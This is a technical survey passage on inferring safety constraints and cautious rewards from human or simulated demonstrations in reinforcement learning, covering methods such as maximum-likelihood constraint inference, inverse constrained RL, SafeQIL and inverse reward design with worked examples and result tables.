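A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a cost function c(s, a) and a budget α added. Let J(π, r) be the expected total of r when the agent follows policy π, and J(π, c) the expected total of c. The agent must solve

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ α

The constraint is hard if the budget is zero, meaning the agent may never take an action that has a cost. With a larger budget the constraint is soft, and the agent may incur some cost as long as the average stays within the budget. Constraint inference works in reverse, inferring the cost from the reward and the behaviour of someone who has solved the problem.

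Most algorithms solve the forward problem through its Lagrangian, the full form of the conversion to r − λc described earlier:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J(π, r) − λ [ J(π, c) − α ]

The multiplier λ is a penalty that rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Suppose breaking the vase at the fork counts as 1 against a budget of zero. The left corridor is then worth 7 − λ, so the robot goes right once λ exceeds 2, the left corridor's advantage without the penalty. λ need not equal the 5 points that the designers think the vase is worth. If the budget instead allows a broken vase on 5% of trips, λ settles at exactly 2, where the two corridors are worth the same to the robot and it can go left on 5% of trips.

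### Choosing the constraint that best explains the demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the backward problem as one of statistics. They assume the roughly rational demonstrator described earlier, but give zero probability to any route that breaks a constraint in the set C:

P(route | C) = exp(R(route)) / Z(C) if C allows the route, and 0 otherwise

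R is the route's total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the routes that C allows. Adding a constraint doesn't change the reward of a demonstrated route, so it can make that route more probable only by shrinking Z(C). The best constraint therefore allows every demonstrated route and rules out as much as possible of what a reward-seeking person would otherwise have done.

With no constraint at the fork, this model gives the right corridor a probability of 12%. Forbidding the left corridor raises that to 100%, so each demonstration becomes 8.4 times as likely. In general, if a person gives up g points by avoiding the shortcut, forbidding the shortcut multiplies the probability of their demonstration by 1 + e^g. Exponential weighting at a temperature of 1 gives the same demonstration a weight of e^−g.

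| Reward given up | Weight in selective imitation | Factor by which forbidding the shortcut raises the demonstration's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 56 |

When a courier gives up 50 points to help someone who has fallen, that one demonstration is overwhelming evidence of a constraint. But by the same calculation, standing still for 50 steps to take a phone call would be equally strong evidence, so constraint inference has the same problem telling caution from error.

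Demonstrations provide almost no evidence of constraints that do not bind. If a third corridor took 15 steps, forbidding it would raise the probability of the right turn by less than a thousandth of one per cent, because demonstrators would rarely take it anyway.

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm considers constraints that each forbid one state, one action or one feature of the environment. It adds the constraint that rules out the largest share of expected behaviour without ruling out any demonstration, then repeats the search. It stops when another constraint would barely reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrated and predicted routes. Adding constraints one at a time may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

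They tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid with a reward for short routes. From 100 simulated demonstrations it identified forbidden states, actions and features, but it missed some constraints, such as a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so agents would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

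Their other test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The team fitted the reward to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, rather than writing it by hand. This handles habit well, because anything people do in both situations is already part of the reward and should not appear as a constraint. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, along with three squares outside it. A lower threshold might have found the missing squares, at the risk of adding more false ones.

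Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one person in 100 goes left, forbidding the left corridor gives that person's route a probability of zero, so the algorithm must reject the constraint. The drivers in the warehouse study all went the wrong way on roads they had marked themselves, so the method would not have learned the rules they broke.

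### Learning a constraint as a function

Scobee and Sastry's method needs a finite list of states and a model of how the environment responds to each action. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed both requirements by training a neural network, ζ(s, a), to output a number near 1 for allowed actions and near 0 for forbidden ones.

Training alternates between two tasks. A learner maximises the specified reward while avoiding whatever the network currently forbids. The program then compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's and adjusts the network, lowering ζ where the learner goes and the expert does not. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids only as much as is needed to explain the expert's behaviour. Retraining the learner after every adjustment would be slow, so the program makes several adjustments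 against the same learner and stops when the comparison becomes unreliable.

One test resembles a carelessly written reward. An agent is supposed to drive clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points each time it enters a marked tile. Without a constraint, it moves on and off one tile and earns more than the expert, who drives around the track as intended. Malik and colleagues also used two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". Both can run backwards more easily than forwards, so the team made an area behind them off limits. The learners reached the expert's level in these tests, as did a variant of GAIL, a well-known imitation method, that the team had given the specified reward.

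The two methods differed when the team reused the ant's constraint on two other robots, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Both robots reached expert level with the constraint learned by Malik and colleagues' method. With the GAIL variant's constraint, they never entered the forbidden area but earned even less than robots trained with no constraint, whose runs ended as soon as they entered it. Malik and colleagues conclude that the GAIL variant had forbidden too much. A constraint can therefore look correct on the task it was learned from and still be wrong on others.

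### A game between a policy and a constraint

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the search as a game between two programs. The policy player maximizes the specified reward without exceeding the expert's cost. The constraint player looks for a cost function that assigns much higher costs to the policies trained so far than to the expert.

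Suppose the constraint player at the fork can put a cost between 0 and 1 on each corridor and starts with no costs. The policy player goes left and earns 7. The constraint player then picks the costs that maximize the difference between the policy player's cost and the expert's. Since the expert went right, it puts a cost of 1 on the left corridor and 0 on the right. The expert's total cost is then 0, which becomes the policy player's budget, so the policy player has to go right and earns 5. In the next round, the constraint player averages over both policies it has seen and chooses the same costs, so the game has converged.

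The budget also limits how often the learner repeats the demonstrators' lapses. If 5% of the demonstrators go left, the expert's average cost is 0.05, and the learner is allowed to go left on up to 5% of trips. Under a KL penalty or pessimism, that share can grow.

Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints found during the game produces a policy π with

J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) and J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) ≤ ε̄T

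Here π_E is the expert's policy, c\* is the true constraint and T is the number of steps in the task. The term ε̄ is the average amount by which the constraint player's choices fell short of the best single constraint in hindsight, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue. The learner therefore earns at least as much reward as the expert, and its extra constraint violation is bounded. The policy improvement theorem gave a guarantee only for the reward.

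The reward half is easy to prove because the expert's policy always fits within the budget, so the best policy within the budget cannot earn less. The safety half requires c\* to be among the cost functions the constraint player can choose. A small ε̄ then means that choosing c\* would not have exposed much more excess cost. The theorem does not guarantee that the program finds c\* itself, because two constraints that differ only in places the learner and the expert never visit are equally good answers.

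Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ant that earns reward for moving forward. One version of the task limited the ant's speed, and another required it to stay on one side of a diagonal line. The experts were programs trained with the true constraint, and each supplied 20 demonstrations. The table also includes an earlier method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which Kim and colleagues adapted for these tasks. A positive number in the last column means the learner was less safe than the expert.

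| Task and method | Error in the learned constraint | Learner's reward minus expert's | Learner's cost minus expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, after 1 round | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position, after 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, earlier method | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed, after 1 round | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, after 10 rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, earlier method | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

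After ten rounds, the learner earned more reward than the expert on both tasks. It was also safer than the expert on the position task, but it still broke the speed limit slightly more than the expert did. These results are averages over three runs, and the team had simplified the inference by specifying which quantity to constrain, so the program only had to find the speed limit or the position of the line. When the team added random noise to the experts' actions, the program no longer recovered the exact constraint, although the learner still earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

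### Forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do

Constraint inference most often fails by forbidding too much. Scobee and Sastry point out that if their algorithm could forbid any combination of states and actions, the best explanation would always be that everything absent from the demonstrations is forbidden, because that makes the demonstrations as probable as possible.

The game has the same weakness. Designers usually reward the learner for randomness during training so that it keeps exploring. Suppose a cupboard opens off the right corridor. The learner sometimes wanders into it, but the demonstrators never do because they have no reason to. The constraint player can make the learner look worse than the expert by penalizing visits to the cupboard. The robot can still deliver parcels, so nobody notices the mistake until a new task requires fetching something from the cupboard.

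The constraint player can also forbid a high-reward route that is harmless. In the version of the fork with an empty four-step middle corridor, the learner tries the middle once the left is off limits, because it returns 6. No demonstrator went that way, so the constraint player forbids it too. This inference would be reasonable if the demonstrators had known about the middle corridor, since someone who cared only about the vase would have used it. If they did not know, the robot loses a point on every trip.

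Limiting what the program can forbid helps with both mistakes. Scobee and Sastry use simple constraints and a stopping threshold, and Malik and colleagues penalise the network for forbidding anything. However, both remedies simply prefer small constraints and add no evidence about the cupboard.

### Demonstrations from several tasks

People doing other tasks can provide evidence about the cupboard. If one of them has to fetch a broom from it, their demonstration shows that the cupboard is allowed. If people on every kind of errand still avoid the corridor with the vase, the case for that constraint is stronger. Kim and colleagues use this idea in a version of the game with several tasks, each with its own known reward and policy player. A single constraint player chooses one cost function for all the tasks.

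The program was tested on a simulated ant in a maze with two starting points and ten goals. The ant could walk through the walls, but every step inside one counted as a violation. With demonstrations of only one task, the program inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each of the ten tasks and then combining them did not work either. When one constraint had to fit all ten tasks at once, the program recovered most of the maze.

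Kim and colleagues also worked out when demonstrations would identify a constraint exactly. This would take as many different experts as there are state-action pairs, each of whom could have earned more reward by breaking the constraint. On a ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves, that means 400 experts. The researchers consider exact identification unrealistic and mostly unnecessary, because the robot only needs the constraint to be right in places where breaking it might increase the reward for some task.

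Their more practical result is that a constraint learned from enough tasks, drawn at random from a fixed range, makes the robot nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks from the same range. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many tasks. The guarantee is an average, so it allows large violations if they are rare enough. It also does not cover tasks outside the range.

### A safe set that needs no reward

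All of these methods compare the demonstrator with a learner that maximises a known reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, CoCoRL, that does not need this comparison. CoCoRL describes each demonstrated policy by its average totals of certain features, such as speed or closeness to other cars, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of those features. If two policies both stay within a limit on such a cost, any mixture of them does too. The mixtures of all the demonstrated policies therefore form a set that is guaranteed to be safe if the demonstrations were. Given a new reward, the learner looks for the best policy in that set.

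Suppose one courier crosses a wet floor on 10% of trips and another on 30%. CoCoRL allows the robot any share between those two figures. It rules out 40%, which might exceed the limit that the couriers respect. It also rules out zero, because the method cannot distinguish a prohibition from a duty, such as stopping to help people. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger allowed set would be certain to be safe without further assumptions.

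A designer cannot just learn one penalty from the demonstrations and add it to every reward. Suppose people may cross the wet floor on at most 30% of trips. Crossing saves 2 points on one errand and 4 on another, so they cross on exactly 30% of trips in both. A penalised learner would choose that mixture only if it were indifferent between crossing and not crossing, which requires a penalty of 2 on the first errand and 4 on the second, so no single penalty explains both. Kim and colleagues' game avoids this problem because it sets a separate multiplier λ for each task.

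Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and can only replay what the experts did, so it might perform extremely badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues' gridworld results support part of this objection. CoCoRL performed identically to a method that just picked the best demonstrated policy, except when the researchers changed how the environment responded to actions.

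Their driving simulation is evidence against the rest of it. The learner saw synthetic demonstrations of left and right turns at a junction, then received a reward for going straight. It stayed safe and earned a high return, while picking the best demonstrated policy worked much worse. A mixture of feature totals can correspond to a manoeuvre that nobody demonstrated. But the learner needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. When the safe set was small, the program sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car then stood still before the junction.

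Lindner and colleagues also tried ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward and no separate constraint. Those learners usually avoided crashes, since crashing lowered their reward anyway. But they broke the constraints that conflicted with the reward, by speeding and driving too close to other vehicles.

### Benchmarks and a simpler method

Much of the early work assumed a hard constraint, one that is never broken, but people often allow themselves to break a rule on rare occasions. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) uses a loop similar to the one in the game, but with a budget for violations that is above zero. Each round trains a policy under the current constraint and then adjusts the constraint against all the policies trained so far. The test environments include simulations based on two datasets of recorded motorway traffic.

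*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a shared set of tests. Five of them use simulated bodies, including the half-cheetah and the ant, and most of these forbid the body from entering part of the area. The scores are the share of runs with any violation and the reward earned before the first violation.

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) used those five tests to examine whether constraint inference needs its added complexity. In the usual game, the program learns both a cost c and a multiplier λ. They prove that λ is redundant if the program can choose any positive multiple of a cost, because it can then learn λc directly. The problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

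Hugessen and colleagues' basic version violated the constraint less often than the benchmark's implementation of Malik and colleagues' method on three of four summary statistics. An improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four. The most useful change was a penalty for assigning any cost to states the expert had visited. Results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that the simpler approach is always better.

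These results are consistent with Lindner and colleagues' argument against a single penalty. Hugessen and colleagues removed the multiplier used while learning the cost from one task, but they note that a learned cost still needs a new multiplier when the robot moves to another task.

They also repeated the half-cheetah test with demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the constraint. Both their improved method and the benchmark's version of Malik and colleagues' method kept violations close to zero. The methods tolerated more violations in the demonstrations than Scobee and Sastry's formula allows, possibly because a run counted as unsafe after a single violation and could still contain many safe steps.

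### What a learned constraint represents

A constraint inferred from safe behaviour may cover more than the thing the demonstrator wanted to avoid. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop. If it is heading straight for a tree 8 metres away and cannot swerve, the driver can no longer avoid hitting it. Control engineers call the set of all states from which a collision is unavoidable, together with the collision itself, a backward reachable tube.

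*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that constraint inference recovers this larger set under idealised conditions. A safe driver never enters any part of the tube, so forbidding the whole tube leads to the same driving as forbidding only the collision, and the recordings can't distinguish the two constraints. An ideal constraint player then marks every state that the learner sometimes reaches and the expert never does, which includes the approach to the tree. Qadri and colleagues based the proof on Kim and colleagues' game because many other methods amount to solving it, a point they cite from *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

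They checked the result on a simulated vehicle steering around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They tested an agile version of the vehicle and a sluggish one, with the agile version able to turn and change speed about twice as strongly. For each version, the learned constraint roughly matched that version's tube. The agile vehicle's tube was hardly larger than the obstacle, which may explain why earlier experiments with agile robots seemed to recover the true constraint.

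A robot that moves in the same way as the demonstrator benefits from learning the tube, because it does not have to work out for itself when failure can no longer be avoided. A more capable robot that learns the same tube becomes too cautious. A sports car that brakes twice as hard could stop in 5 metres, but the first car's constraint would still keep it 10 metres from the tree at that speed. Transferring the constraint to a less capable vehicle causes less trouble. A lorry that needs 20 metres to stop can start from the car's constraint and work out its own braking distance.

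Qadri and colleagues argue that passing a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one also causes excess caution. This appears to conflict with their assumption that the sluggish robot's tube contains the other robot's. A sluggish robot that is still safe can stay outside its own tube indefinitely, and so avoid the smaller tube inside it. In the braking example, the lorry needs 20 metres whether it is avoiding the tree or the car's whole tube.

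A person teaching a robot nearly always moves differently from it, so some mismatch is normal. As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. This would keep the tree in the final constraint and remove most of the braking distance.

### What designers must supply

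Except for CoCoRL, these methods assume that the specified reward describes everything the demonstrator was pursuing apart from the constraint. Suppose the left corridor has no vase, but the right one passes a coffee machine where people like to stop. They go right, giving up 2 points for the coffee, and the program infers that the left corridor is forbidden. Any goal missing from the reward can lead the program to infer a false prohibition in this way. Fitting the reward to behaviour in a similar scene, as Scobee and Sastry did with their volunteers, would reduce the problem if the designers could find a scene where the constraint does not apply.

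The demonstrator must also be at least as safe as the designers want the robot to be. The game permits the expert's own rate of violation, so a robot that learns from drivers who speed on one trip in five may speed as often. CoCoRL cannot exclude a demonstrated policy that broke a limit, so it treats every mixture that includes that policy as safe. Nearly all the experts in these experiments were programs trained to respect a constraint that the researchers had chosen. The main exception is the 16 volunteers, who were avoiding a visible obstacle rather than observing a courtesy.

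Finally, the program must be able to express the constraint. At the fork, it could forbid the left turn, the square where the vase stands or the breaking of vases. All three rule out the same route and explain the demonstrations equally well, but only a ban on breaking vases would be useful in another building. The program cannot express that ban if vases are not among the robot's features. On the ten kitchen tables, a robot that does not observe the laptop would see someone take the straight path, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would have to allow that path on every table.

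## Writing the demonstrators' caution into the reward or the critic

Constraint inference produces an explicit rule, which helps only if the program can express it. Designers can skip the rule and use the demonstrations to change the scores that the learner trains on. The learner still learns to choose the actions its critic rates highest, but those ratings no longer depend only on the specified reward. If the new scores rank the careful turn at the fork above the shortcut, even a Q-filter will keep the demonstration.

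### Rewards for agreeing with people

Wu and Lin (2018) proposed an early method of this kind, ethics shaping, in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They worried that a reward covering only the goal could, for example, lead a robot to rob a pharmacy because that is the quickest way to get a drug. Recording experts at every task is expensive, so they use recordings of people doing anything at all, such as wandering around a shopping district in the case of a supermarket robot. The method assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to achieve.

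The program first estimates a human policy, P_H(a|s), from the recordings. It then compares this with the learner's policy, P, and adds a bonus or penalty to the specified reward.

| What people do | What the learner does | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never take the action | Takes it more often than people | −cₙ · KL(P ‖ P_H) |
| Almost always take the action | Takes it less often than people | +cₚ · KL(P ‖ P_H) |
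| Anything else | Anything | 0 |

The designer sets the thresholds for "almost never" and "almost always" and the scales cₙ and cₚ. The penalty discourages prohibited acts such as cutting in line, and the bonus encourages duties such as helping an injured person. Where people's choices vary, the learner is free to maximise the specified reward. A fixed penalty for departing from the demonstrator would apply even there.

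Suppose the human policy goes right at the fork 99% of the time and both scales equal c. When the learner is equally likely to go either way, the KL divergence is 1.61 nats. The left turn therefore loses 1.61c points and the right turn gains the same amount, so the right turn gains 3.23c points relative to the left. That outweighs the shortcut's 2-point advantage if c is above 0.62. If a duty required the learner to give up 50 points, c would have to be above 15 to protect it. The designer has to guess how much reward people would give up, as with the Q-filter's tolerance margin.

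Wu and Lin tested the method on a robot that fetches milk from the far corner of a ten-by-ten grid. The grid contains 16 babies, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by entering its square, but hurts a quiet baby by doing so. The specified reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step, so the babies don't affect the reward. The shortest trip takes 18 steps, and 48,620 routes have that length.

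With ethics shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and the extra objectives did not significantly slow its learning. It comforted more babies than the simulated people had because it learned to plan its route to collect the bonuses, while they helped only when they were already next to a crying baby.

This is a fairly easy test for a binding constraint because so many routes are equally short. The robot can avoid many of the babies without giving up any reward, so even a small penalty can determine which route it takes.

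In the two driving tasks, the specified reward is −20 for a collision and +0.5 for driving straight. In the first task, injured cats lie in some of the lanes. Ethics shaping significantly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant change in collisions or reward. In the second, elderly people with dementia are trapped in the traffic, and the car rescues them by driving through their positions. The shaped learner rescued significantly more people than the unshaped one, had about as many collisions and earned slightly less reward.

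None of the three tasks used data from real people. In the milk task, the "human" recordings came from a random walk that followed the two rules about babies 95% of the time. The experiments therefore show that a learner can pick up rules the researchers put into the data, but they do not test whether ordinary recordings of people contain such rules in a form the learner can find.

The formula for the human policy is also doubtful, because it treats each recorded action as a vote that the action is right, with a confidence of 0.95. Each extra vote for one action over another multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If 51 people turn right and 49 turn left, the odds are 19², or 361 to 1, so the estimated human policy almost always turns right.

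This makes the method robust to a few hasty demonstrators, who would rule out the constraint entirely in Scobee and Sastry's algorithm. But it can turn a slight preference into an ethical rule. Wu and Lin want recordings of people with many different goals so that ordinary choices will vary. Even if 100 people chose between two corridors at random, however, several more would typically choose one than the other. A confidence closer to 0.5 would reduce the problem.

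### A critic that gives unfamiliar states low values

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) also change how the critic learns, in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, starts with the specified reward and recordings of safe behaviour, then practises the task itself. As it practises, it trains a discriminator to estimate φ(s), the probability that a state came from the demonstrations and not from the learner's own attempts. The reward for each step becomes

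R(s, a) = φ(s) · r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s)

When a state resembles the demonstrated ones, φ is close to 1 and the specified reward r counts almost in full. In an unfamiliar state, φ is close to 0, so r hardly counts and the logarithm gives a large penalty.

SafeQIL also limits the critic's ratings in unfamiliar states. For each one, it finds the most similar demonstrated state and estimates the value of what the person did there. If the critic rates an action in the unfamiliar state above that value, training pushes the rating down. Another training term uses the demonstrations, with the full specified reward, to teach the critic that demonstrated actions are worthwhile.

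The table applies the new reward to the fork, including the version with an empty middle corridor that nobody has used. It assumes φ is 1 at the fork and in the right corridor, and 0.05 in the other two corridors.

| Route | Specified return | Return under SafeQIL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, 3 steps, breaks the vase | 7 | −6.3 |
| Middle, 4 steps, empty | 6 | −9.2 |
| Right, 5 steps, demonstrated | 5 | 5 |

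The robot now goes right and spares the vase. The other two routes lose nearly all of the 10 points for reaching the goal, because the robot earns those points when it leaves an unfamiliar state. Unlike pessimism, this protection does not weaken with practice, because each trip down the left corridor gives the discriminator another example of behaviour that people did not show, so φ falls further there.

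The middle corridor is harmless, but SafeQIL rates it lowest because it has more unfamiliar states than the left corridor. The robot therefore needlessly loses a point on every trip.

The limit on the critic's ratings adds less protection at the fork, and its effect depends on which states the program matches. The first square of the left corridor is worth 8 points of specified reward. If the program matches it with the first square on the right, which is worth 6, the limit lowers the left turn's rating only to 5, the same as the right turn's. If the program instead matches squares by their distance from the goal, the limit is 8 and changes nothing.

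### Tests with careful human demonstrators

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In simulation, a point robot had to reach a goal among obstacles or move in a circle within boundaries, and a car had to press buttons or push an object. People steered the robots by keyboard and recorded 40 runs of each task without a violation. The learners received these recordings and the task reward, but no signal for violations.

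The comparison methods included Malik and colleagues' constraint inference, in two configurations, and a variational version that estimates a distribution over possible constraints. Another was an imitation learner whose only reward was a discriminator's score. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which SafeQIL builds on, trained on the specified reward without demonstrations. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average violation cost over three training runs.

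| Method | Reach goal | Circle | Press buttons | Push object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| SAC, specified reward only | 27.5 / 49 | 58.8 / 392 | 19.5 / 299 | 1.5 / 245 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |
| Constraint inference, first configuration | 23.2 / 63 | 28.4 / 178 | 0.3 / 222 | 0.0 / 203 |
| Constraint inference, second configuration | −0.5 / 43 | 8.2 / 34 | −15.8 / 146 | 1.2 / 179 |
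| Variational constraint inference | 21.9 / 63 | 26.3 / 5 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
| Imitation only | 7.2 / 45 | 11.9 / 34 | 0.1 / 98 | 0.8 / 88 |

On the first three tasks, SAC earned more reward than the careful people while committing many violations, as expected when a constraint is binding. But on the pushing task, SAC earned less than the people did, so skill must also explain part of the gap.

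SafeQIL reduced SAC's violation cost on every task, by between 30% and about 92%. However, it still committed violations, while the demonstrators committed none, and it largely failed at the two car tasks, where its rewards were negative. It matched the demonstrators' reward only on the circle task. Papadopoulos and Vouros judge that SafeQIL balanced safety and reward best on the goal and button tasks, variational constraint inference did so on the circle task, and imitation did so on the pushing task. They also tuned the methods to improve this balance, which requires cost measurements that a designer with an unstated constraint would not have.

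They then removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time on the goal task. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34 to 45, the highest of any version. Without the limit on the critic's ratings, the average cost fell slightly to 29, although results varied more between runs. This fits the calculation at the fork, where the penalty accounted for most of the effect.

When the team collected two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, nearly every method lost reward, safety or both. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrators' strategies drifted over several days, so that they took conflicting actions in similar states, but did not test this. If they are right, demonstrators need to be consistent as well as safe, even though several routes may respect the same constraint.

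This experiment is nearly a direct test of selective imitation. It has careful human demonstrators, a reward that omits the constraint and a count of violations, but no learner with a Q-filter. Other researchers could add one, because Papadopoulos and Vouros have released their code and recordings.

### Whether a learned reward works for a new learner

A designer might hope to reuse what such a program has learned to train other robots. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) examine this in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They divide the reward into a known part for the task and an unknown "common-sense" part that applies to every task. The common-sense part can include small penalties, such as one for using electricity, that a strict prohibition can't represent.

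The experiments used a simulated robot arm and two simple examples of common sense: moving part of the arm at a target speed and keeping the size of its actions near a target. A learner and a discriminator trained together on expert demonstrations of a single task, and the learner picked up the right behaviour. But a new learner trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same task. With a speed reward learned on a different task, the arm reached only 20% to 50% of the target speed.

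The first learner's success was therefore poor evidence that the reward was right. During training, the discriminator only has to correct the current learner's mistakes, and those corrections may not help a learner that starts from scratch. Glazer and colleagues found that training one shared reward on many tasks solved the problem, much as demonstrations of several tasks had helped constraint inference. SafeQIL's discriminator also learns from a particular learner's mistakes, so designers should run a similar test before reusing its penalties.

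### Treating the written reward as evidence

The methods so far add information from demonstrations to a reward that they otherwise accept. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer has certain environments in mind and tends to write rewards that work well there:

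P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp( β · average true return of the behaviour it produces in the training environment )

The number β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. The program works backward from this formula to find which true rewards are plausible. Any two rewards that fit the designer's choice equally well remain equally plausible, even if they assign different values to something absent from the training environment.

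The robot then plans cautiously by sampling several plausible rewards and picking the route with the best worst-case score. Averaging the rewards would ignore the uncertainty, because the robot would plan only for the mean. The scores also need a common reference point. If they are measured relative to staying at the start, for example, the robot tends to stay there when very uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward that favors reaching a target quickly and crossing dirt rather than grass, without considering lava. The training map has no lava, but 5% of the test map is lava. A robot that optimized the reward as written often drove through the lava, while one using inverse reward design mostly avoided it.

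The result held even when the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Lava produced unfamiliar numbers, and rewards that penalised them were as plausible as the written reward. This partly addresses the problem of constraints that a program has no feature to express. But both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The inverse-reward-design robot faced a harder inference because the written reward now depended on the labels and not directly on the 50 numbers. It had to find a reward based on those numbers that would produce the same behaviour as the written one, and work out how uncertain that reward was.

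Suppose the designers wrote their reward for a building without vases, and the robot at the fork considers vase penalties of up to 10 points. The left corridor's worst case is then 7 − 10 = −3, so the robot goes right. It would also use the empty middle corridor, which contains nothing new, and earn the extra point that SafeQIL gives up. The same caution can keep a robot away from good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest asking the designer about anything new.

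The method has a more serious weakness when the vase was in the building all along. Suppose the designers choose between a reward that sends the robot left and one that sends it right, and β is 1. They choose the first with probability 88% if they don't care about the vase, and 5% if they value it at 5 points. Observing that choice therefore multiplies the odds that they don't care, rather than value the vase at 5 points, by about 19. The method can't distinguish a designer who overlooked the vase from one who doesn't mind breaking it. It assumes that designers make random errors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic ones to future work.

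Careful demonstrations could correct this mistake. Under the roughly rational model used earlier, each person who goes right makes it 8 times as likely that people value the vase. Two such people multiply the odds by 64, which outweighs the factor of 19 from the written reward. But multiplying evidence this way is reliable only if both models of human behaviour are right. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study what to do when one or both are wrong. When two rewards conflict, their algorithm considers a wider range of possible rewards, which makes its result less informative. They found that it balanced breadth and informativeness well in a toy environment.

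Designers can also provide more evidence by writing more rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has them write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these into one. A designer writing a reward for a building with a vase in it may remember to account for the vase.

### Switching between two policies

Policy orchestration keeps the specified reward and the demonstrators' caution apart until the moment of action. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. They train one policy on the specified reward. They train another on a reward inferred from demonstrations of constrained behaviour. A third program, the orchestrator, looks at the current state and picks which policy acts next. It learns to maximise

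λ · (value under the inferred reward) + (1 − λ) · (value under the specified reward)

where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1.

They tested this on the video game Pac-Man, in which a player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a special pellet briefly lets the player eat ghosts, which are worth 200 points each. The team forbade eating ghosts but conveyed this rule only through 100 demonstrations. Obeying it lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370, so this is a clear case of a binding constraint, unlike the milk grid.

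The demonstrations again came from a program. The team trained it with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost and then made it act randomly on 3% of steps to imitate human error. The policy trained on the specified reward scored an average of 1,676 over 100 games. The constrained policy scored 1,269 and ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game.

The orchestrator ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22, so a designer who set λ slightly too low would get almost no protection. The inferred reward explains most of this abrupt change. After rescaling, it subtracts about 930 points for each ghost, while the game awards 200. On immediate points alone, a ghost therefore stops being worth eating when λ exceeds 200/(200 + 930), or about 0.18. The observed threshold is probably higher because each move also affects the rest of the game.

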